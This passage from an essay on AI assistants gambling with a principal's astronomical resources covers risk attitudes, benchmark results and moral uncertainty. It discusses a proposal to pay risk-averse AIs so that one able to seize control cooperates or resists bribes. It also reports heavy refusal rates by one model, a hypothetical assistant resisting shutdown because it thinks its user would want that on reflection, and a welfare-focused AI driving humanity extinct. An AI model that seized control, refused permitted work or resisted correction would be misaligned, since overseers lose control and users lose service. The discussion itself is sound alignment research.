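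Respecting each person's caution separately can also produce a result that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose a single coin decides both Tomas's gamble and that of a neighbour with the same attitude, with Tomas winning on heads and the neighbour on tails. Each refuses, so together they keep two galaxies, but if both had accepted, they would have had three between them however the coin landed. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites several proofs that deferring to individuals' attitudes conflicts with a planner's wish to choose what is sure to turn out better. Here the assistants can avoid the conflict with a contract to split the winnings, which guarantees each principal a galaxy and a half. Where no such contract is possible, one proposal is that public risks are justified if a person with the population's average attitude would accept them. That rule would still expose Tomas to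 risks he would refuse for himself.

Thoma gives reasons on both sides of the moral proxy problem without choosing between them. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and companies and governments can stay neutral by letting each person set their own agent's attitude. People also feel responsible for what their agents do, and living with the results of choices they would never have made is a burden. On the other side, designers decide thousands of cases at once, and to copy individual caution they would have to ignore the total deaths it causes across those cases. Luck also partly determines whose self-driving car meets a stumbling pedestrian, which is a reason to hold the makers responsible instead of the owner.

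Even if the designer and the user share responsibility, we still have to choose whose attitude to risk the assistant follows. A designer could fairly object to being blamed for avoidable deaths caused by users' caution, and a user could object to being blamed for a gamble that only makes sense across thousands of cases. For galaxies, the arguments seem to favour following the individual's attitude. The principal has a claim to their share of the galaxies, whereas a driver has no claim over a pedestrian's life. An assistant can also usually pool independent risks by contract when its principal wants to.

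Some shared rules would benefit everyone by their own standards. Drivers might all be better off if their self-driving cars used the same considerate settings, because each driver gains when others adopt them. The race to reach distant galaxies is similar, since each competitor wastes resources on speed only because the others do. A shared speed limit could leave them all better off without anyone changing their attitude to risk.

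### An AI that is careful with its own pay

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to be averse to risk over their own resources, for reasons unrelated to a principal's preferences. Suppose an AI has goals its makers never intended and believes it has a 50% chance of seizing control of everything. If it values resources linearly, it would cooperate only in return for at least half the universe. If it is sufficiently risk-averse, a modest but reliable payment would be enough.

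Forethought proposes the utility function 1 − e^(−α*w*), where *w* is the AI's own wealth in dollars, including the present value of future pay, and α sets how cautious it is. With α = 0.01, $100 gives a utility of 0.63, $300 gives 0.95, and no amount gives more than 1. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. It prefers cooperation if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) is above 0.5, which happens once the promised sum *x* reaches about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is worth about ten cents a day.

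Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because adding the same sum to every outcome never changes the person's choices. An AI with this function doesn't take more risk as it gets richer, and if it refuses a bet once, it also refuses a series of such bets. Tomas, like Samuelson's colleague, would refuse one 50-50 bet to win $200 or lose $100 but accept a hundred. At α = 0.01, the AI refuses both the single bet and the hundred. It wants to keep the average of e^(−0.01*w*) low, and each bet multiplies that average by 1.43, so a hundred bets are far worse than one. Forethought takes this as a reason to think that reflection would not lead an AI to abandon its caution.

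The same attitude would be disastrous if the AI applied it to a principal's share. If the star systems had a price in dollars, an AI with this attitude would value the opening gamble at only about $69 more than the one star system left after a loss. But Forethought proposes the attitude only for the AI's own wealth, and argues that the right payments can make such an AI take any attitude to risk with someone else's. Hedge funds already do this with traders, who tend to be more cautious with their own money than their employers want them to be with the fund's.

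If an AI with α = 0.01 earns $100 for every galaxy its principal ends up with, it gets a utility of 0.63 from keeping one galaxy and an average of 0.48 from the opening gamble. It therefore refuses the gamble, even if its principal values galaxies linearly. The principal can instead choose payments that make the AI's utility proportional to their own. If the principal values galaxies linearly and is sure to end up with fewer than six, paying −100 × ln(1 − *x*/6) dollars for *x* galaxies gives the AI a utility of exactly *x*/6. For a principal with the value function *w*/(*w*+1), where *w* counts star systems, the payments could make the AI's utility half the principal's value.

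| Share ends as | $100 a galaxy | Pay for a linear principal | Pay for a principal with *w*/(*w*+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star system | almost nothing | almost nothing | $28.77 |
| One galaxy | $100 | $18.23 | $69.31 |
| Three galaxies | $300 | $69.31 | $69.31 |
| AI's choice | refuse | accept | refuse |

Under the second schedule, the AI accepts whenever the chance of winning is above one in three, as the linear principal should. The arrangement costs less than $70. It works regardless of how much the AI already owns, because that wealth adds the same amount to every outcome.

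With the schedule alone, an AI that expects to earn $18 for loyal service would betray its principal for a 50% chance of a large bribe. The principal can fix this by adding a flat wage of $394 or more, which the AI loses if it betrays them. The wage doesn't depend on the share, so it doesn't disturb the schedule. Forethought argues that outsiders would then struggle to outbid the principal. If the AI thinks the principal has a 51% chance of paying $394 and an outsider has at most a 50% chance of paying anything, it stays loyal even if the outsider offers the whole universe.

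The scheme also works only if someone knows the principal's attitude to risk, since writing the payment schedule means writing down their utility function. Paying the AI therefore moves the problem of finding out what the principal wants from the AI's design to its contract. The payments must also depend on results, and results from distant galaxies arrive late. Forethought suggests paying later for work that is hard to judge, and calculates that a payment of $394 today would have to rise to about $633 if it were made in five years. At that discount rate, a payment due when news arrives from Andromeda, more than two million years away, would be worth almost nothing to the AI. The principal would have to pay for good forecasts instead, and an AI that wanted to mislead them could exploit that.

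Forethought raises other objections to its own proposal. If α is too high, the AI will prefer a likely small theft to a less likely but much larger honest wage. At α = 0.01 it would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 99% chance of stealing $10, but at α = 0.1 it would steal. An AI so powerful that it is nearly certain of seizing control would not settle for any wage, because the argument requires the AI to think it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in taking over.

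For a principal, the most important objection is that an AI's risk aversion about its own pay may spread to other things it cares about. Forethought gives the example of an AI that wants only human welfare and is risk-averse about it. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly, because of a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent such a future. Forethought therefore advises against building AIs that are risk-averse about welfare and pursue it as an unconstrained goal, and prefers AIs that follow instructions within rules. An assistant that cared directly about its principal's galaxy could go wrong in the same way, by protecting it from risks the principal wants to take.

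Nobody can safely test whether an AI that learned caution in small gambles would stay cautious if it had a real chance to seize control. Forethought reports that in its early experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomical stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also found that training a model's character can produce risk aversion outside the situations used in training. Its experiments covered Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, and it leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to pay such a model to cooperate.

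### How current models choose for people

Even without special training, a language model tends to take or avoid risks to some degree, and its user may never have chosen that tendency. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) suggests that models have stable risk-taking "personalities", which differ between models and generations.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested whether models choose differently depending on who benefits. They offered nine models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, or a smaller number of tokens for certain, and found the certain amount at which each model switched. A model that maximises the average switches at about 9.5, because the certain amounts rise in whole tokens. These are the switching points for six of the nine:

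| Model | Choosing for itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five models were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did not meaningfully distinguish between the two. Mikaelson and colleagues had told the models to estimate what the human would prefer, but gave no other information about that person. The cautious models were therefore relying on a general assumption that people are risk-averse, which is close to the average attitude that some propose using for public risks. That is a fair guess for most users buying ordinary insurance, but it is not evidence of whether a particular principal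 would risk a galaxy.

The models also became more cautious as the amounts grew. In another test, each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, and the averages ran from $10 to $10 million. At $10, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash found a certain amount about 5% below the average as good as the gamble, and at $10 million the gap was about 15%. For Sonnet 5 the gap grew from 10% to 24%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8%. For a person with no other wealth, a constant γ would give the same gap at every scale, 13% if γ were 1 and 25% if γ were 2. At $10 million the models behaved roughly like such people with γ between 0.6 and 2, but their gaps grew with the amounts. A user who tested an assistant only with small sums would therefore underestimate its caution with large ones, and even $10 million is tiny compared with astronomical resources.

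The models differed most in how they handled realistic situations. Most treated a choice about crops or bus routes as arithmetic and picked the option with the higher average. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models do this more than older ones, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro rarely accounted for the possibility that further amounts of a good might be worth less. Such an assistant treats every principal as linear by default, so it would accept the opening gamble on Ana's behalf unless she told it otherwise.

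Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen situations. In one answer it chose a certain 6% annual return for a teachers' pension fund over an even chance of 12% or 2%, although it had calculated that the gamble had a higher average return. It cited the fund's fixed obligations, fiduciary duty and the standard of a prudent investor, and added that the teachers had not consented to the risk. It would have preferred a mixture of investments, which the law would also suggest. But its caution was less consistent than that of its rivals. When it repeated the same choice, its switching point varied with a standard deviation of about 0.31 tokens, compared with no more than 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Whether it saw the options together or separately changed its switching point by almost 1.5 tokens.

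Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused 69% of requests to choose tokens for a human. When the question was how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option came first. Refusing also has consequences, because the principal then keeps their galaxy whether or not they want to.

All of these tests used even odds and hypothetical rewards, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the results may not predict what models do as agents. The tests also can't show whether a model chooses a smaller certain amount because it expects extra money to be worth less to the user or because it dislikes the risk itself. None of them offered tiny chances of enormous prizes, where linear and bounded principals disagree most.

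## Can a person's attitude to such stakes be found out?

An assistant that follows a person's attitude to risk must first find out what that attitude is. Nobody has ever chosen between gambles over astronomical resources, so the evidence has to come from what people say about risk, how they behave when the stakes are ordinary, and how they answer hypothetical questions.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish three senses of "preferences". Stated preferences are what a person reports, revealed preferences are those that best explain their behaviour, and deep preferences are those that would best satisfy their underlying values. They set deep preferences aside because these are the hardest to elicit. For each way of measuring stated and revealed preferences, they ask whether it is valid, meaning that it actually measures attitudes to risk, and reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results.

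### Lotteries, questionnaires and track records

The best-known laboratory method is a list of paired bets. In the economists Holt and Laury's 2002 version, Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment is 10% in the first row, 20% in the second, and so on up to 100% in the tenth. B has the higher average payment from the fifth row on, so a person who cares only about the average switches there. Someone with log utility and no other money should switch in the ninth row, and someone with γ = 2 in the tenth. Between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition.

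Most such experiments use imaginary money or small sums, which limits what they show. When Holt and Laury paid real money, participants were more cautious than in hypothetical choices. Participants also became more cautious as the stakes rose, but not when the money was imaginary. Holt and Laury concluded that people typically underestimate how much they will avoid risk. Questions about gambling with galaxies are also hypothetical, so a principal who says yes to the opening gamble may feel differently when the assistant is about to place it.

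The methods also disagree. People are much more risk-averse when selling lotteries than when buying them, and they behave differently when choosing between two bets than when naming a price for each. In a 2014 review, Holt and Laury found that different methods even rank the same people differently, so a person who looks cautious on one test may look bold on another. An assistant therefore can't correct for the disagreement just by adjusting each method's results up or down.

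Asking people directly seems to work better. Dohmen and colleagues surveyed 22,000 Germans and found that a question about how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general tendencies. Questions about smoking, traffic offences and choice of occupation also helped, and predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. But Holt and Laury's review found little evidence that choices in lottery tasks explain the risks people say they take in life. Survey answers and lottery choices may measure different things.

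Dohmen and colleagues also found that attitudes to risk in different areas of life, such as driving, health and money, correlate at about 0.5, so attitudes in one area account for only about a quarter of the variation in another. Someone who gets to the airport at the last minute may still be careful with their pension.

Track records avoid some of these problems. A trading app, for example, records what its user did and which other stocks they could have bought that day. But an assistant could wrongly assume that the user considered and rejected options they never looked at. And even a perfect record of how someone invests their savings could mislead an assistant about what they would do with a galaxy, as with the woman who starts building monuments only after she is rich.

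Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical lotteries. They suggest asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, sorting them into five broad classes, and then adjusting to what each person does in a particular area, without applying those adjustments to other areas. This is sensible for booking flights, where the most cautious class gets to the airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest one hour before. But the same classes are of very little use to the assistant when a galaxy is at stake. The chance of winning needed to make the opening gamble acceptable ranges from one in three to near certainty, with only a 1 in 75 billion chance of losing, and two people who both answer "5" could be at opposite ends of that range.

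A more specific question would reveal more. Dohmen and colleagues asked people to imagine winning 100,000 euros and being able to put any part of it into an asset that would either double or halve in value, with equal chances. Suppose the assistant asked the same question about a galaxy:

| Principal | Part of the galaxy to stake |
|---|---|
| Linear and risk-neutral | all of it |
| Ana (square root of galaxies) | all of it |
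| Logarithmic | half |
| *w*/(*w*+1) | about a quarter |
| Tomas (linear value, *r*(p) = p²) | none |

Ana and Tomas give the same answer to the opening gamble, but they are at opposite extremes on this question. Ana would stake everything, because she would keep half a galaxy even if she lost. Tomas would stake nothing, because he needs an even-odds bet to gain at least three times what it could lose, and this one gains only twice as much. A few questions like this could distinguish most of the principals in the earlier sections, if the answers reflect real attitudes. Someone who has never thought about it might say "half" because it sounds moderate.

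### What refusing a $100 bet would imply

A person's attitude to bets over galaxies can't be found by scaling up from their attitude to ordinary bets. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, by the economist Matthew Rabin (2000), shows why. Suppose a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however much money they had. Many people would refuse that bet. If they refuse because extra wealth is worth less and less to them, and they maximise expected utility, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum.

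Suppose the principal's last $100 is worth 1 to them. Since they refuse the bet, the next $110 must be worth at most 1. They would refuse the bet again if they already had that $110, so a second $110 is worth at most as much as the last $100 of the first $110, which is worth at most 10/11 as much as the whole $110. In the same way, each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before. Since 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … adds up to 11, no gain, however large, is worth more than 11 to them.

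The first $200 they lose is worth at least 2, and by the same reasoning each further $200 lost is worth at least a tenth more than the last. A loss of $1,000 is therefore worth at least 2 + 2.2 + 2.42 + 2.66 + 2.93, or about 12.2. That is more than 11, so no prize is large enough.

An assistant that fitted a utility function to this one refusal would conclude that its principal wouldn't risk $1,000 on a coin flip to win the whole affectable universe. A similar result holds even if the principal refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. Rabin calculates that someone who refuses to risk $100 to win $125 on a coin flip whenever they have less than $100,000 should, with $90,000, refuse to risk $600 to win $36 billion.

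Rabin concludes that diminishing returns to wealth can't explain people's caution about small bets. He thinks loss aversion is a better explanation, meaning that people judge results as changes from their present situation and mind losses more than equal gains. If he is right, the answer to the opening gamble may depend on when the assistant asks. Suppose a loss counts twice as much as a gain. A principal who already thinks of the galaxy as theirs weighs a gain of two galaxies against a loss of one that feels like two, and is indifferent. If the assistant asks before the principal has received anything, no result counts as a loss, and the gamble's average of one and a half galaxies beats one. Receiving the galaxy earlier shouldn't change whether the bet is a good one, so an assistant that relied on either answer would partly be measuring the effect of its own timing.

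Small bets might still be informative about people like Tomas. Under his theory of risk, an even chance of winning counts as a 25% chance at any scale, so he can refuse to risk $100 for $110 without also having to refuse absurdly good bets. The assistant could estimate his risk function from small bets, then ask about risk-free choices, such as how long he would work for a second galaxy, to find out how much he values it. But this assumes that he would be as cautious with a galaxy as with $100, which is doubtful given the evidence that attitudes differ between areas of life.

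### Asking someone else to choose

An assistant could also learn from people who know its principal, or from how human advisers choose for their clients. That works only if people choose for others roughly as those others would choose for themselves, or get it wrong in a predictable way. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) combined many experiments comparing how people choose for themselves and for others. On average, choices for others were slightly riskier, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports that the earlier paper also found more cautious choices for others, by 0.66 to 0.78 standard deviations, in studies with hypothetical high-stakes scenarios. A small average can therefore result from large effects that partly cancel out.

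Other reviews don't agree on a pattern. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) covered 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others. People took more risks for themselves in medical decisions and fewer in decisions about relationships with other people. In financial decisions, the difference depended on whether the question described the results as gains or losses. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes the abstract of a further meta-analysis, which found that people were more cautious for others when losses were possible but found no difference when only gains were.

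Mayiwar ran four experiments with 1,337 professionals and employees in Norway. Financial advisers chose a pension investment for themselves or for a client, and managers made choices about layoffs that affected themselves or a colleague. Risk-taking did not differ consistently between choices for oneself and choices for someone else. The smallest difference each experiment could reliably detect was between 0.25 and 0.39 standard deviations, so the results are evidence against large effects in decisions like these, but the experiments could easily have missed an effect as small as Polman and Wu's average. In every experiment, however, participants took more risks when the same options were described as losses instead of gains.

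The differences that do exist between choosing for oneself and choosing for others may come partly from emotional distance. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* found that the less close people felt to the person they were choosing for, the more their choices moved towards the option with the highest average payoff. Most participants were cautious for themselves and became bolder for others, while the roughly 10% who were bold for themselves became more cautious. If that pattern held for galaxies, a stranger choosing for the principal would tend to accept the opening gamble, whatever the principal's own attitude to risk.

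Even one person's choices for others are hard to predict. *Risk taking on behalf of others* reports that only 3% of participants took consistently more risk, or consistently less, with someone else's money than with their own across three tasks. So if a friend chooses on the principal's behalf, the assistant can't work out what the principal would choose by applying a standard correction.

### Present wishes and preferences on reflection

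All these methods assume that the principal already has an attitude. Few people have considered whether value has a ceiling, or whether a galaxy of happy people matters less if there are many others like it. Someone who hears the question for the first time will probably answer, but they may make up the answer on the spot. The assistant then has to decide whether to act on what the principal says now or on what they would say after thinking it through.

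Paul Christiano and Wei Dai debated a version of this problem while discussing competition with AI systems that have goals of their own. Christiano proposes a "strategy-stealing assumption", named after a term from game theory. It says that for any strategy these systems could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with equal resources has a similar strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. By flexible influence he means resources and power that people can decide how to use later, since they don't yet know what they want. If the assumption holds, and AI systems control 1% of the world's resources while people control the other 99%, people should end up with about 99% of the universe's resources on average.

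Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, people can't use an AI's strategies if the AI doesn't do what they want. But he considers the assumption a good enough approximation to act on. It is attractive for a principal with no view about galaxies because, if it holds, the assistant can gather and protect resources now and leave the philosophical questions for later.

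Dai replied that an assistant that respects its user's present wishes will repeat the user's mistakes. People plan badly compared with an ideal strategist who pursues their true goals, and they may care less about the distant future than they would after reflection. A rival AI that makes no such mistakes could exploit them. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. The player may see the opponent taking better positions but be unable to stop it without letting an AI that plays to win make every move. He sees a deep tension between an assistant that stays under its user's control and one that does well for them in the long run.

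Christiano answered that he meant wishes like making money and staying in control of it, as the user would understand them on reflection, and not passing ideas such as a hunch that car companies are profitable. Users often can't tell whether they are really in control, so an assistant that is to keep them in control has to go by what they would think if they understood the situation. On this view an assistant serves the user's preferences on reflection, even when it is only deciding what to do next. It should do no worse than its rivals as long as it understands that they are gathering more useful resources and that its user would want it to keep up.

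Another participant objected that people change their minds when they reflect, so an assistant that follows the reflected view will often displease the person using it. Christiano replied that he would still prefer an AI that satisfied his actual preferences to any other kind. He thinks imagining an idealised process of reflection is the best available way to capture those preferences, but he accepts that it could fail, for example if the reflected person turned out to be selfish and opposed the present person's values.

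Dai then raised the harder case of an assistant that might resist its user's attempt to switch it off because it believes the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that people may want to require AI systems to always accept correction, as a safeguard, even if that isn't what they would prefer on reflection. Dai also doubted that learning to accept correction would be enough, since the assistant would have to learn how its user wants to reflect and start from an accurate picture of the user's mind.

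For the opening gamble, the two positions can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a principal tells the assistant to keep the galaxy because gambling with it feels greedy, but after years of thought they would count every galaxy equally and be neutral about risk. An assistant that follows the present wish gives up half a galaxy on average. An assistant that follows the reflected one places a bet the principal has forbidden. If it loses, the principal is left with a single star system, and the assistant has to justify the loss by saying they would have agreed. Suppose instead that the principal is eager to bet, but on reflection would find their galaxy almost as good as anything could be. Obeying them gives an even chance of losing half of all the value they could have, with almost nothing to gain.

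Christiano considers it much better for an assistant to do what the user wants, which might mean getting into a good position and asking them later, than to estimate the user's final values and optimise for them. An assistant holding a galaxy for the user would therefore keep it and return to the question once the user has thought about it. If the offer has expired by then, the assistant has in effect refused it.

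The idea of flexible influence doesn't settle the choice either. Suppose a thousand hostile AIs with linear goals and a thousand human principals each own a galaxy, and each can take the opening gamble independently. If the AIs accept and the people refuse, the AIs end up with about 1,500 galaxies and the people keep 1,000, so the people's share falls from 50% to 40%. To a linear principal, this is the kind of loss that strategy-stealing should prevent. A principal with a low ceiling has lost almost nothing, provided the AIs leave them alone, and would have been foolish to copy the gamble. Christiano's assumption concerns how much influence people gain on average, but the assistant is still trying to find out whether the average is what matters.

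Christiano lists a similar failure, in which some agents don't mind risking destruction and so can use productive but dangerous strategies that cautious agents can't copy. He doesn't think this is a big problem, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. That reply doesn't apply to gambles over separate galaxies, where a reckless owner can lose everything without destroying anyone else.

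### Does the assistant have to answer the question itself?

Philosophers who have worked on fanaticism and separability for years still disagree, perhaps because their conclusions depend on which implication each of them finds hardest to accept. One person can't accept trading a certain utopia for a 10% chance of a larger one, while another can't accept that the happiness of ancient Egyptians should affect whether to have a child. An assistant that tries to predict what its principal would conclude on reflection may therefore face a different task from answering the philosophical question. The two tasks would be the same if everyone who thought carefully about large stakes reached the same conclusion.

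If people differ in this way, the assistant's task is partly psychological. It could predict that the person it acts for will end up with a ceiling without judging whether ceilings make sense, much as a lawyer can predict a juror's vote without knowing whether the defendant is guilty.

The assistant would still have to do much of the philosophy itself, even if it left the final judgement to its prediction of what the principal would conclude. Someone who reflected for years would meet arguments that nobody has thought of yet, and the assistant can't predict how they would react to an argument it hasn't thought of.

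The assistant would also have to decide what counts as thinking well. Christiano notes that a brute-force search might find an argument that could convince someone to devote the future to making the universe as complex as possible, and he wouldn't conclude that this was fine just because the person was convinced. Equally effective arguments might exist that value is linear in resources and that it has a low ceiling. An assistant could get either answer by choosing which argument to include in the imagined reflection.

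In 2025, Dai ran a small test of how well AI models predict a person's views. Someone had asked him whether he would be willing to outsource philosophy, and he answered that finding a safe way to do so had been his main goal for decades. He then asked several models how Wei Dai would answer. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted his answer correctly, and it got the answer wrong on a second attempt. GPT-5 in effect predicted that he would say no because he wouldn't trust current AI systems. Dai has written a great deal publicly about what he wants, so he should be easier to predict than most people.

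This was one question put to a handful of models, since replaced by newer ones, so it only illustrates the problem. GPT-5 mistook his doubts about today's systems for a sign that he didn't want the thing at all, which is like taking a principal's nervousness about a bet as proof that they put a low ceiling on the value of resources. The person he was talking to hadn't expected his answer either, and suggested that if someone's true values depend partly on how they choose to develop them, people who start out slightly different may end up far apart.

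Dai could check the models' answers immediately because he already knew his own. Nobody can check a prediction of what a principal would think about galaxies after a century of reflection until that century has passed. The assistant can test itself on smaller questions that the principal hasn't considered yet, by writing down its prediction, giving them a week to think, and comparing the answers. It can also repeat the long prediction with the same arguments in a different order. If the imagined principal values resources linearly in one run but puts a low ceiling on their value in another, better prediction won't help, because reflection doesn't lead this person to a single answer.

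The principal may already have views about how they want to reflect, even if they have no views about galaxies. They can say whether they want to hear the strongest case on each side, which people they trust to argue with, and whether the assistant may try to persuade them. People know these situations from experience, so their answers are likely to be more reliable than a number on a risk scale.

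## What should the assistant do while the person is unsure?

A person who needs decades to think may get an offer that expires tomorrow. Ruth, for example, owns one galaxy. She has heard the arguments for linear value and for a ceiling of the form *w*/(*w*+1), and thinks each view is 50% likely to be right. Her assistant should accept the opening gamble if value is linear and refuse it if value has that ceiling, so it may not know what to do even if it understands Ruth perfectly.

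### Averaging the views

One method is for the assistant to score each option on each view, weight the scores by Ruth's credences (how likely she thinks each view is), and pick the option with the highest average. Philosophers call this maximizing expected choiceworthiness, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) devotes a chapter to it. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) favors a different method but calls this one the most popular.

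Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate it with someone who divides their credence equally between three utilitarian views. The last column gives the average.

| Future | Value unlimited | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

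A guaranteed common-sense utopia is therefore as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction. The 0.0001 is a placeholder for a far smaller number, but using the true number would hardly change the average.

The result does depend on scoring extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view. Rescaling a utility function doesn't affect any choice, so a view doesn't fix its own scale. If we multiply the scores in the unlimited column by 1,000, common-sense utopia is only as good as a 0.17% chance of the best future.

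Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several ways to set the scale, using two policies. The safety-focused one gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of a near-best future and 5% of extinction. The upside-focused one gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of a dystopia. If we treat the near-best future as the best and the dystopia as the worst, the scores in the table above give these averages:

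| How the scale is set | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Same distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Same variance, all four futures equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Same variance, worst future at 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

The scores can be compared only within a row. When the scores for extinction and the best future are held fixed, the upside-focused policy is far worse than extinction, because dystopia scores −10,000 on the view that limits only good.

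Variance scaling divides each view's scores by their standard deviation across possible futures, so that no view generally has more at stake than another. The result depends on how likely each future is. If all four are equally likely, the upside-focused policy scores higher. If the chances are 5% for the best future, 45% for common-sense utopia, 0.1% for the worst and 49.9% for extinction, the safety-focused policy scores twice as high as the upside-focused one. Using their own assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill found that the two policies scored close together, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

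Pairwise comparison rescales the scores of two views using something they agree on. The view that value is unlimited and the view that limits only good both count suffering linearly, so they should give the worst future the same score. Matching those scores multiplies every score in the unlimited column by 10,000. The two views with a limit on good agree about how far the best future is above extinction, so their scores stay as they are. The upside-focused policy then scores ten times as high.

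Moorhouse and MacAskill reject scales tied to the best or worst feasible future, because such scales depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On such a scale, that discovery would have cut the weight of the unlimited view by a factor of a billion in any choice with fixed effects. It seems absurd that learning the universe is larger should make people care less about the size of outcomes.

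Ruth's answer to the opening gamble also depends on the scale used to compare the two views. If her present galaxy is worth 1 on both views, the gamble averages 1.125 across them, which is more than 1, so the assistant should accept. If all 20 billion galaxies together are worth 1 on both views, the gamble gains one part in 40 billion on the linear view and loses 0.25 on the bounded one, so the assistant should refuse. If the first star system is worth 0.5 on both views, the linear gain is 25 billion, and Ruth should accept even if she thinks the linear view has only about a 1 in 100 billion chance of being right.

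Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that, on the most plausible methods, views without a ceiling should count for more when every option is better than extinction. If their pairwise argument is sound, a little doubt about ceilings is enough to make Ruth act as if she had no ceiling. But many philosophers deny that comparisons between moral views make sense at all. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a strict moralist who recognises only permissions and prohibitions, and a utilitarian who recognises only better and worse.

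### Dividing the share

Ruth could avoid comparing the views by dividing her galaxy between them. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this proportionality, the principle that someone with *x*% credence in a theory should use *x*% of their resources as it recommends. In their example, Jane is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split her fortune, and say that some large donors, including the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, appear to give away billions on this principle.

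Averaging hardly ever leads to splitting. Suppose Jane has 60% credence that a dollar does five times as much good if it goes to deworming rather than soup kitchens, and 40% credence in the reverse. If she gives *d*% to deworming, the average value is 260 + 0.8*d*, which is highest when deworming gets everything. If the credences were 49% and 51%, soup kitchens would get everything.

Splitting also protects a person against a view they barely believe. However large the stakes are on that view, it determines the use of only a small share of the resources.

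One objection to splitting resources between moral theories is that the parts can cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is a grave wrong. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the two donations cancel out, although on both theories buying malaria nets would be better than wasting the money. In another of their cases, someone has enough bricks to block only one of two flooding mineshafts, saving either ten giraffes or twenty canaries. If they split the bricks between the shafts, all the animals die.

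For Ruth, splitting is safe but wasteful. If she can bet any part of her galaxy on the same terms, the assistant stakes half and keeps half. On the linear view, she gets only half the available gain, an average of 1.25 galaxies instead of 1.5. On the bounded view, the 50 billion star systems she keeps leave her within two parts in 100 billion of the maximum, so the assistant could have staked nearly all of them with almost no loss.

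### Bargaining between delegates

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that people who are unsure about morality should imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain, and the person does what the parliament then decides. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, recommend proportional chances voting, under which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so that a bare majority can't decide everything.

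Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the parliament with a market. Each delegate owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in its theory, and delegates may trade when both sides gain. The method selects the deal with the highest Nash product, which is the product of the delegates' gains compared with what they would get without an agreement. A deal that gives two delegates gains of 4 each scores 16, and one that gives them 2 and 6 scores 12. Multiplying one delegate's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice of deal stays the same and nobody has to put the theories on a common scale.

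Ruth's delegates could agree to have the assistant set aside 1,000 star systems and stake the rest of the galaxy. On the linear view, this gives up one part in 100 million of the gain. On the bounded view, Ruth still has 99.9% of the maximum if she loses and practically all of it if she wins, whereas with no reserve she would average 75%. The size of the reserve hardly matters, because any reserve from a hundred to a billion star systems gives her at least 99% of what she could get on either view.

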